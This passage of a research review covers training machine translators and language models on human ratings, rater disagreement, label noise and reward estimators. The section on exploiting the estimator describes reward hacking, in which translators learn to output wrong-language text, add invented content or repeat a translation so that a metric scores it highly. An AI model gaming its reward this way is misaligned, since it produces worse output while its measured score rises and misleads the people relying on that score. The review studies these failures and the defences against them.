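When users rate the product instead of the translation, the error does more harm if the system learns from logged ratings. If users rated several translations of the same title, sampled from the system during training, a dislike of the product would lower all the ratings equally and cancel out in the policy gradient. eBay's log had only one translation per title, so training made translations more likely for popular products and less likely for unpopular ones, regardless of translation quality.

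Student ratings did improve a translator in 2018. About 16 students rated each translation, and they were not shopping and saw no photos.

### Two control runs

Without the shuffled ratings and the random subset, the eBay study could easily have reported a gain of 6 BLEU from user feedback. Anyone who trains a translator on ratings can run the same checks:

1. Train the system on the real ratings and measure the gain on new text.
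2. Shuffle the ratings among the translations and train again with the same settings. If there is an estimator, shuffle before training it, and leave any auxiliary data unchanged.
3. If the ratings serve to select translations, also train on a random subset of the same size and on the full set.
4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, and count only the difference between real and shuffled ratings as the contribution of the raters.

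Shuffling the ratings keeps the number of one-star and five-star ratings the same but breaks their connection to the translations. If training on shuffled ratings also improves the system, the improvement comes from something else, such as new text or imitation of a better system. Repeated runs matter because results can vary between runs by more than the effect being measured. In the eBay study, the BLEU score of the system trained with the estimator had a standard deviation of 0.85 over two runs.

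A constant reward is an easier but weaker check than shuffled ratings. Choshen and colleagues gave every translation a reward of 1 and reached 30.72 BLEU, compared with 30.73 for real rewards, which was a good reason to doubt the rewards in their experiment. But subtracting the average reward cancels a constant reward, while shuffled ratings still vary and produce the same kind of training steps as real ones.

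Researchers now use similar controls outside translation. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an extra reward based on comparing attempts raised a software-repair model's success rate from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random extra rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the comparisons evidently helped.

The random-reward control has to use the same model as the main experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of one language model on the same outputs with the same random rewards and getting different results. So if one model fails to improve with random rewards, that does not prove that another model's gain came from the ratings.

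### Training on users' corrections

The closest recent work on translation uses corrections instead of ratings. Companies collect them anyway when professionals edit machine translations before publication.

*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections to technical terms at the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", for example, and the right one depends on whether the text is about goods, data or a phone call. The team selected 123,518 cases in which an editor had replaced one dictionary term with another. Training the system to imitate the corrected sentences raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. Further training that put extra weight on the terms and taught the system to prefer the correction to the original raised it to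 56.3%.

As at eBay, imitation produced most of the gain. A version trained only to imitate the corrected terms, without learning which terms the editor had rejected, reached 56.1%, although its overall translation quality fell slightly. Berger and colleagues note that editors differ in which term they choose, so noise may limit what the system can learn here too.

Corrections can also mislead a system when the editors make no mistakes. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to use corrections of translations by Amazon's older systems to improve a newer one. An editor's version is usually better than the old translation but may be worse than what the new system already produces.

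The standard method for learning from such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred version more likely relative to the rejected one. For English–Hindi, it made no real difference to the share of segments that passed every quality check (−0.4 percentage points). The team's own method tends to make both versions in the pair less likely, especially the rejected one, while a penalty protects the new system's own translation. This method raised the share by 14.9 points according to an automatic judge and by 13.8 points according to professional translators. For English–Turkish, where the team had not selected the corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points according to the automatic judge.

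Most of the Hindi improvement was in style and fluency. The system replaced formal vocabulary with the conversational words that Amazon's style guide requires. The share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points when scored by the automatic judge and by 3.5 points when scored by the translators.

Outside translation, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the feedback in what people write to chatbots, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of these replies in training helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

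## When the translator learns to exploit the estimator

A reward estimator can agree well with raters on a test set and still damage the translator that trains on it. The test measures the estimator's errors on translations that existing systems produced, while training pushes the translator towards whatever scores highest, including translations that the estimator wrongly scores highly. The estimated reward then keeps rising while the translations get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

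### Why a good average score does not protect

Suppose an estimator scores 99% of a translator's outputs exactly right. These outputs deserve 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The remaining 1% are fluent sentences in the wrong language. They deserve 10 points, but the estimator gives them 95 because its training data contained hardly any such sentences. On a random sample of outputs, this estimator overrates outputs by an average of only 0.85 points.

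Now let the translator produce n translations of each source and keep the one with the highest estimated score:

| Translations per source | Kept translation is in the wrong language | Average estimated score | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70 | 69 |
| 4 | 4% | 76 | 73 |
| 16 | 15% | 81 | 69 |
| 64 | 47% | 88 | 48 |

The estimator helps when it chooses among four translations, because it usually finds the best of several correct ones. When it has 64 to choose from, it picks a sentence in the wrong language almost half the time.

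Training repeats this selection. If the translator produces eight versions of each source and learns to imitate the selected versions perfectly, the share of outputs in the wrong language grows from 1% to 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Real training is slower, but a fault can likewise stay rare for a while and then appear in most outputs.

Real estimators have similar gaps, since WMT's raters see few sentences in the wrong language, invented passages or endless repetition.

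### Rising rewards and falling quality in 2024

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear account of the problem. The team trained two translators, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's multilingual model NLLB, by the method in the example. Each translator produced eight versions of a source text, a reference-free COMET model scored them, and the translator was trained on the highest-scoring one. The team tracked quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. In three of four settings, the estimated reward rose while the BLEURT score fell.

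One Chinese source text was a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The estimator scored a correct English translation at 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that continued with five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German. Both faults were rare early in training but became much more common later.

He and colleagues added a simple rule. If a translation was too long or too short for its source, or if a language identification program found the wrong language, it could not win. These are the BLEURT scores:

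| Translator and languages | Before | Estimator alone | Estimator with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English with Chinese and German | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| NLLB, English with Chinese and German | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2, Ukrainian with English and Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, Ukrainian with English and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

NLLB lost 18 points on the Ukrainian pairs with the estimator alone, but gained more than 6 with both the estimator and the rule. The rule made almost no difference where the estimator alone had worked well.

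Professional translators then compared Llama 2's translations from before training with those from after training with the rule. They judged the later translation at least as good for 92.5% of English–Chinese sentences and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. This shows that training on an estimator can be safe, but it does not show that the rule was responsible, because the translators did not compare versions trained with and without it. For English–Chinese, the BLEURT score was slightly higher without the rule.

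The rule also has an obvious limit. An invented detail in a sentence of normal length and in the right language passes both checks.

### Checking the language and the words

Larger estimators still have these weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used the largest MetricX-24 model to train LLaMAX, a translator with 8 billion parameters that covers about 100 languages. Their training method, GRPO, samples several translations of each source and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%.

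A much smaller translator learned a stranger exploit, which was to write every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference and receives all the texts as one input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

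reward = MetricX score + 20 × F

where F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A program links words with similar meanings, and F combines the share of source words that have a link with the share of translated words that have one. With 10 source words, 12 translated words and 9 links, the shares are 0.9 and 0.75, and F is 0.82. Ten invented words without links would lower F to 0.56 and cost the translation about 5 points of reward. Omissions lower F as well, because they leave source words without a link.

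The results below include spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits text into word pieces so it works across many languages. The xCOMET scores count any output in the wrong language as a complete failure.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (references: 62) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX alone | 92% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
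| MetricX and both checks | 4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The language check alone raised xCOMET by 7 points but lowered spBLEU by 4, because the translator still added too much. The word check brought the translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU above its starting point, but xCOMET dropped slightly. Someone who chose between the two rewards by xCOMET would have picked the worse one.

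Raters preferred the fully trained version to the original for 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese translations, found the two equally good for 34%, and preferred the original for about a quarter. For English–Kannada, they preferred the fully trained version for 51% and found the two equally good for 39%.

### Adding BLEU to the reward

Another remedy combines a learned metric with one that counts matching words, such as BLEU. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 sentences from ten sources, including laws, subtitles and web novels. When the reward was only COMET or CometKiwi, which both measure similarity of meaning, BLEU fell rapidly. According to the paper, the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Both scores rose when the reward was the sum of BLEU and COMET.

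BLEU probably helps because its errors differ from the estimator's. A vague paraphrase may be close to the source in meaning, and a copied word matches it exactly, but neither shares many word sequences with the reference. But BLEU needs a reference translation for every training sentence.

Not every estimator rewards copying. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gave CometKiwi-XL untranslated source texts in place of translations. It scored them 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for the references. Texts that began with half the source and ended with half the reference averaged 0.38. Copying may still score well on individual texts, and a translator trained with this estimator would learn to copy those.

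### Retraining the estimator as the translator changes

Rules and BLEU leave the estimator unchanged. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead updated it while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Its first estimator learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's and was right 99.5% of the time. Recognising which of two systems wrote a sentence is easier than judging its quality, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the estimator could judge quality.

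When Qwen trained on this estimator, it began to add content that was not in the source. The estimated reward kept improving, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse. Li and colleagues explain that the estimator had learned only from Qwen's original translations and could no longer judge what Qwen was writing.

They therefore alternated between training the translator and the estimator. After each round, they generated new translations with the updated translator and trained the estimator to score GPT-4o's versions higher. They also reused some older translations so that the estimator would still recognize earlier faults.

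| Subtitles, Chinese–English | Accuracy as rated by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| Round 1 | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| Round 2, updated estimator | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| Round 3, updated again | 3.06 | 66.5 |

A single update to the estimator made the translator more accurate than imitating GPT-4o did. In the third round, accuracy fell again even though the CometKiwi score kept rising, so retraining the estimator wasn't enough to keep the translator accurate.

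Li and colleagues then taught the estimator to predict BLEU as well. Only the estimator needed reference translations, so the translator could train on this prediction without them. On WMT's English–Chinese texts, BLEU rose from 34.8 in the first round to 39.4 in the third, whereas without the BLEU prediction it had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1.

This process used no human ratings. For the subtitles, GPT-4o both wrote the model translations and judged the results, so the gains there may partly come from Qwen learning to write like GPT-4o.

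### When the evaluation shares the estimator's errors

Over-optimisation is easy to miss if the same metric, or a similar one, both supplies the reward and measures the result. When He and colleagues trained NLLB without their rule, its COMET score for Czech–Ukrainian rose from 57.3 to 73.8, but its BLEURT score fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and its outputs had severe wrong-language errors. The COMET model that measured quality was similar to the one that supplied the reward, so both probably overrated translations with the same faults.

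Pombal and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, when a system uses a metric to choose among candidate translations, evaluating its output with the same metric or a related one can severely distort the scores of individual translations and make them agree less with human judgement.

Metrics of different kinds can disagree even when the translator isn't exploiting the estimator, however. When RIVAL's translator trained without the BLEU prediction, it lost 3.2 BLEU on English–Chinese between the first and third rounds but gained 2.3 points on CometKiwi. Ye and colleagues treat this pattern as reward hacking, while Li and colleagues see it as a sign that the translator was exploring freely at the level of meaning. Either could be right, because BLEU depends so much on the reference's wording, and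 someone has to read the translations to find out which.

Ye and colleagues had people judge translations by their final 14-billion-parameter model. Their main automatic measure of quality averages BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, and they also used BLEU and COMET as the reward in training. On this measure the model beat the far larger DeepSeek-R1 by 66.6 to 65.4 on familiar kinds of text and by 66.5 to 65.6 on others. But when professional translators compared the two on 100 sentences, they preferred DeepSeek-R1 47% of the time and the new model 41%. That difference is too small to show that DeepSeek-R1 is better, but it doesn't support the new model's lead on the automatic measure. The translators also preferred another large model, DeepSeek-V3, by 40.5% to 27.5%, although it had scored slightly lower than the new model on familiar text.

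The same problem occurs in released products. Cohere's North Small Translate, whose weights are public, got worse in a few languages when it trained on a language model's judgments. Kocmi and colleagues report that gains in other languages kept its average score, also assigned by a language model, at about 80, and that a short round of preference training aimed at the remaining problems raised it to 81.8.

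Cohere's finished model beats the general-purpose Command A+ in one evaluation but not in another. A GPT-5.6 judge scored it higher on WMT's 2026 texts, by 83.6 to 76.5, while xCOMET scored it slightly lower on older texts, by 80.6 to 81.0. The judge's scores may be inflated because similar judges helped select the model's training data and supplied its reward. But the older texts may be too easy to reveal differences between good systems, as Kocmi and colleagues argue. They also found that a language model ordered translations the way people did in 51% of pairs, compared with 45% for xCOMET.

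Human evaluators found that early versions of the model handled tone, formality and idioms poorly, and Cohere created additional training data for these.

### WMT's two rankings in 2025

WMT ranked the systems in its 2025 competition twice, first by automatic scores and then by human ratings. The automatic ranking averaged the scores from three learned metrics and two language-model judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published it in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that some systems had been optimised for these metrics and might have inflated scores. Some teams had used one of the judging methods as a reward.

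Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems and put Gemini 2.5 Pro first overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good for its size. Among systems with public weights and at most 20 billion parameters, it was in the top group for ten language pairs.

The scores for English–Egyptian Arabic show where the automatic ranking went wrong:

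| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Combined rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| Command A, tuned for WMT | 0.621 | 0.311 | −7.0 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 5.6 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 8.3 |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT far ahead of Gemini, while both judges rated Gemini higher. Cohere's two entries allow a closer comparison because one is a tuned version of the other. Cohere gave the tuned version preference training and had it generate several translations of each text, from which a metric chose one. Four of the five automatic scores were higher for the tuned version. But human raters placed the original third for Egyptian Arabic, and the tuned version no higher than fifth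 for any language pair.

The variety of Arabic used may explain much of this reversal. Raters gave Modern Standard Arabic a score of zero, while automatic judges tended not to penalize it, and the tuned version may have used it more often. We can therefore tell from the two rankings that the metrics overrated certain systems, but not how much of this came from training on the metrics.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came only 21st of 35 in the automatic ranking for English–Bhojpuri. For that pair, the organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, because nobody had established that learned metrics work for Bhojpuri. The system may be weak in Bhojpuri because it is small, but optimising for learned metrics also could not have helped it win this ranking.

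### Warning signs and remedies

Some signs of exploitation are easy to monitor during training: the share of outputs in the wrong language, the length of outputs relative to the source, and repeated text. A reward that climbs unusually fast is also suspicious. In He and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose much faster without the rule. With the rule, quality improved in all four settings, even in one where the reward fell.

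**Early stopping** means keeping the version of the translator from before quality declined. It would have worked in two of He and colleagues' four settings, where BLEURT rose and then fell. In another, BLEURT fell from the beginning, so there was no improved version to keep. Early stopping also requires a quality measure that training hasn't exploited. RIVAL's subtitle translator scored highest on CometKiwi in its third round, but GPT-4o rated it highest in the second.

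**Staying close to the starting model** usually means subtracting a penalty that grows as the translator's probabilities move away from their original values. A weak penalty offers little protection. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in all their runs, including the one that ended with 92% of outputs in the wrong language. By their formula, making an output 99 times as likely adds a penalty of only about 0.04, while GRPO scales the rewards for each source to a standard deviation of 1.

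Ye and colleagues varied the penalty's weight while training with a combined BLEU and COMET reward. The model reached 30.1 BLEU without a penalty, 30.8 with a weight of 0.005 and 29.7 with a weight of 0.05. A moderate penalty helped slightly, and a strong one lowered the score. Because the combined reward was already preventing the worst exploitation, this experiment doesn't show whether a penalty could do so alone.

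**Using several estimators** helps only if they make different mistakes. In the invented example, a second estimator that gave wrong-language sentences 10 points would lower their average to 52.5, and they would almost never win. If it also gave them 95, nothing would change. Averaging five scores did not prevent WMT's misleading ranking in 2025, and its organisers note that learned metrics often correlate highly with one another. Combining BLEU with a learned metric worked better for Ye's and Li's groups, presumably because the two kinds of score have little in common.

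The result should also be checked with an unrelated metric that isn't part of the reward. BLEURT scores revealed the collapse that COMET had missed, but He and colleagues caution that most openly available learned metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings. A metric with a different name may therefore miss the same errors. BLEU and chrF aren't trained on ratings, so they are useful for warning of a problem, even if they can't distinguish a bad translation from an unusual one.

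**Fresh human ratings of current outputs** are the most direct check. In the invented example, 8% of outputs are in the wrong language after the first round, so a random sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Before training, when the share is 1%, the chance is only about 40%. Rating the outputs with the highest estimated scores first would reveal the problem sooner.

The new ratings can then go into the estimator's training data, much as RIVAL's updated comparisons did. RIVAL shows that such updates can help, but it used GPT-4o's translations as the standard and doesn't show how many human ratings each round would need. Human ratings would be needed most for languages in which both estimators and language-model judges are weak.

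## What carries over to reward models for language models in general

Chatbots and other general language models usually learn from pairwise preferences between answers to the same request. In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues pointed out that studies of summarisation and language modelling had promoted such comparisons without evaluating their reliability. Researchers have since measured agreement in several preference datasets and found it about as low as among the students who rated translations in 2018.

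### How often people prefer the same answer

Early figures for agreement on preference labels are a little over 60%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with 63% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one rater's choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports published error rates of 20% to 40% of preference pairs.

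More recent studies cover other kinds of rater. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 crowd workers re-judge pairs from HH-RLHF. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge legal documents written by a language model. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on automatically generated answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days.

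| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | One rater and the majority of three others | 62.7% |
| *TaP* | Raters and each other | almost 80% |
| Wu | Crowd workers and the labels in HH-RLHF | 56.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | One lawyer and the majority of the others | 66.2% |
| Jha | Two experts, on a five-point scale | 49.9% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Raters and themselves | 68.0% |

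These percentages are only roughly comparable. Agreement with a majority tends to be higher than agreement with one person. Jha's experts chose from more than two answers, which lowers agreement, and the lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents.

These percentages cannot be compared directly with α, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs when the answers appear in random order and ties are not allowed. Random choices would match on half of the pairs, so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is 0.5. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.37, so α is 1 − 0.37/0.5, or 0.26. The students who compared translations reached an α of 0.24.

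The gap is widest when raters give nearly everything the same label, as in Carletta's example. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two raters agreed on 97.75% of the items, but Cohen's κ, a chance-corrected measure for two raters, was −0.010.

Agreement also gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If one answer in each pair is better and each rater independently picks the worse one with probability e, two raters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and α equals (1 − 2e)².

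| Two raters agree on | α | Wrong labels (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.12 | 33% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% |

As in translation, averages remain useful despite this much disagreement. Experts and crowd workers ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically. But Jha calculates that the ranking had a 28% chance of differing between groups of raters, and that the chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range.

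### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the effect of wrong labels, researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with dialogues from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts. In one experiment, a reward model trained on the labels chose the best of 20 answers from a language model. In the other, the language model was trained directly on the preferences with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the resulting answer to the original model's answer.

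| Method, model and task | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama 3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
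| DPO, Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so a reward model's gain is how far its win rate exceeds 50%. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the reward models' average gain by about a sixth, and flipping 40% reduced it by more than half. Realistic noise reduced the gains of Nguyen's translation systems by about 30%.

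The original labels already contain errors, so the models tolerated more noise than the column headings show. If a quarter of the dialogue labels were originally wrong, flipping 20% of them leaves 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% wrong, and flipping 40% leaves 45% wrong. Llama's reward model still chose clearly better answers after training on labels with 40% flipped.

How far a model's score drops varies a lot between experiments. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues flipped, DPO's score dropped only about 5 points, from 84.5% to 79.6%, in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), while Wang's two models lost 16 and 17 points.

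In a more controlled study in 2024, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's judgments as the truth, so they knew exactly what share of the labels was wrong. When that share was below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

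Wrong labels also harm training where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds measurable drops in performance when 20% to 30% of the answer keys are wrong, and finds no safe level of error. A wrong key causes the same grading error each time the model attempts the problem, so further attempts don't cancel it.

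Raters probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones, although with 75 comparisons that gap could be due to chance. When Wu flipped the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest reward differences, the reward model lost nearly all of what it had learned, but it kept most of it when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest differences. Experiments that flip preferences at random may therefore underestimate the harm from real rating errors.

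Some consistent errors are nevertheless harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Shifting every label by one level hardly changed the model's accuracy, because it also learned the boundaries between levels. Learning the boundaries corrected for the shift in the same way that standardising a generous rater's scores corrects for their generosity.

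### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites earlier work in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better language models. Its own experiments on reasoning suggest that a model's tolerance for noisy rewards depends on how well it already suits the task. A model that is already strong at the task may therefore improve even with a poor reward, making the reward look better than it is.

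Accuracy on test pairs can also miss changes in which answers a reward model prefers. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but changed which answer it preferred in 11% of the test pairs. Wu also reports that the average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers halved once 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another. Halving this difference matters less than changing the order of the scores, because choosing the highest-scoring answer depends only on that order.

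Wu then had the reward models choose among up to 64 answers. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and with half of them flipped the choice was no better than random. The reward models' scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, as in over-optimised translation systems. The reward model trained on the unflipped labels judged the answers, so the result measures distance from that model, not from what people want. Wang and Gao also used models as judges, and people might have noticed a larger or smaller difference.

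Accuracy also doesn't show whether a reward model scored the worse answer slightly higher than the better one or much higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that its method cut the number of errors on a standard test from 433 to 282, and the average reward difference in those errors from 3.8 to 0.5. Smaller mistakes should do less damage in training. But rewards have no fixed unit, so part of the drop in the average difference may come from the new model using a narrower range of scores.

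### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Unlike the 2018 study of translation, most of the evidence from other tasks favours comparisons, but less clearly than the headline figures suggest.

Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same chatbot answers. In 58% of 500 cases, the comparison disagreed with the scores. This includes cases where a rater gave both answers the same score and then preferred one. Choosing at random among three equally common verdicts (first, second or equal) would produce conflicts 67% of the time, so 58% is not much better than chance. Most conflicts involved answers of similar quality. Raters also seemed to apply different standards, giving higher scores to answers with more information but choosing the more accurate answer when comparing two.

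The choice of protocol then affected the evaluation. Bansal's team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference answer, selecting with the comparison-trained model improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 points, and selecting with the score-trained model by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the score-trained one. Evaluating with the same protocol that supplied the training data may therefore overestimate the benefit.

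In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers judged documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. They compared documents for some tasks and scored them against a list of criteria for others. The lawyers chose the document intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, and when scoring they gave the better one more points 54.2% of the time. A comparison took 1.9 minutes, and scoring one document took 4.7. When the lawyers' judgements were pooled for each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores.

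The better documents were also longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, they estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. Removing that share across all the comparisons would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the result for points. Length may be part of quality in legal work, since a thorough answer needs more words. The experiment also tested only one set of criteria, and a simple overall score might have done better.

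In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Leniency can't explain the difference, because it doesn't affect a rater's ranking.

### Mistakes or different wishes

People may choose different answers because some of them make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose 60% of votes favour a brief answer over a detailed one. Perhaps everyone would be better served by the brief answer but picks wrongly 40% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of people always want brevity and 40% always want detail.

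| | Everyone wants brevity, 40% mistakes | 60% want brevity, 40% want detail |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the brief answer | 60% | 60% |
| Reward difference under Bradley–Terry | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| A rater repeats their choice | 52% | 100% |
| People whom the brief answer suits | 100% | 60% |

A reward model learns the same thing in both cases, so the language model learns to be brief. In the second case, brevity does not serve four people in ten.

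One reason to treat disagreement between raters as error is that people are inconsistent in their own choices. If they repeat only 68% of those choices after three days, even people with identical preferences would agree no more often than that. Agreement in most preference datasets is not far below 68%, so noise could explain most of the disagreement, although the 68% comes from ten people on one kind of task.

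Correcting labels can also help. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a reward model disputed, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for Reddit summaries, and DPO then produced a better model on both datasets. A judge that shared the reward model's preferences would also favour the new model's answers, so it matters who judged them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting when the training data mixed opposite preferences.

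In Wu's experiment, crowd workers chose an answer, and the next page sometimes showed them the other one as their choice and asked for a reason. They didn't object in 91% of 200 cases, and many justified an answer they had rejected. Ordinary rating tasks don't swap answers, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. Some of the reasons fitted the original choice, so at least some people had a real preference and didn't notice the swap.

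The evidence that people's preferences really differ comes from people who answer consistently but disagree with each other. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked researchers to compare places to publish. Only 3.3% of choices contradicted the ranking inferred from the same person's answers, yet respondents differed widely from one another. The students who compared translations in 2018 also agreed with themselves more than with each other, but the pattern was weaker.

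Such differences are likely for open-ended requests, where several answers can be equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each answer to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", and they often split almost evenly. Reward models matched people's average ratings less well where raters disagreed or the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because small errors easily reorder answers that deserve nearly the same score.

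Disagreement between groups of raters is weaker evidence than it seems that the groups want different things. In MultiPref, when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Jha treats this as a difference between the groups. But if all four raters wanted the same thing and each independently picked the wrong answer 18% of the time, the groups would pick opposite winners in about 9% of such cases.

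Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both sides assume too much, because some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. They propose repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers, none of which should change a genuine preference. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13 points out of 100. If the inconsistent raters had erred only at random, the average should have barely moved.

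Consistency alone can't settle the question. A rater who never checks facts can be consistently wrong, and two raters can each be consistent while judging different things, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive. Researchers could also point out a factual error and see whether the rater changes sides, as someone who had made a mistake should. They could then check whether a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than the majority's choices do. If so, the disagreement reflects something stable about that person, which a single reward discards.

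The answer affects how to train. Wang and colleagues propose a loss for noisy labels:

loss = −ln [(eᵈ + a) / (eᵈ + 1)], with a = η / (1 − η)

Here d is the reward of the answer marked as preferred minus that of the other, and η is the assumed share of flipped labels. If η is 20% and a label contradicts the model by 3 points (d = −3), the gradient with respect to d has a size of 0.12, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss. With 40% of labels flipped, this approach raised the win rate of Llama's summaries from 69.1% to 77.5%. The derivation assumes that every pair has one right answer. If the dissenting labels come from people with different preferences, the model learns to ignore those preferences.

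### What translation has and general answers lack

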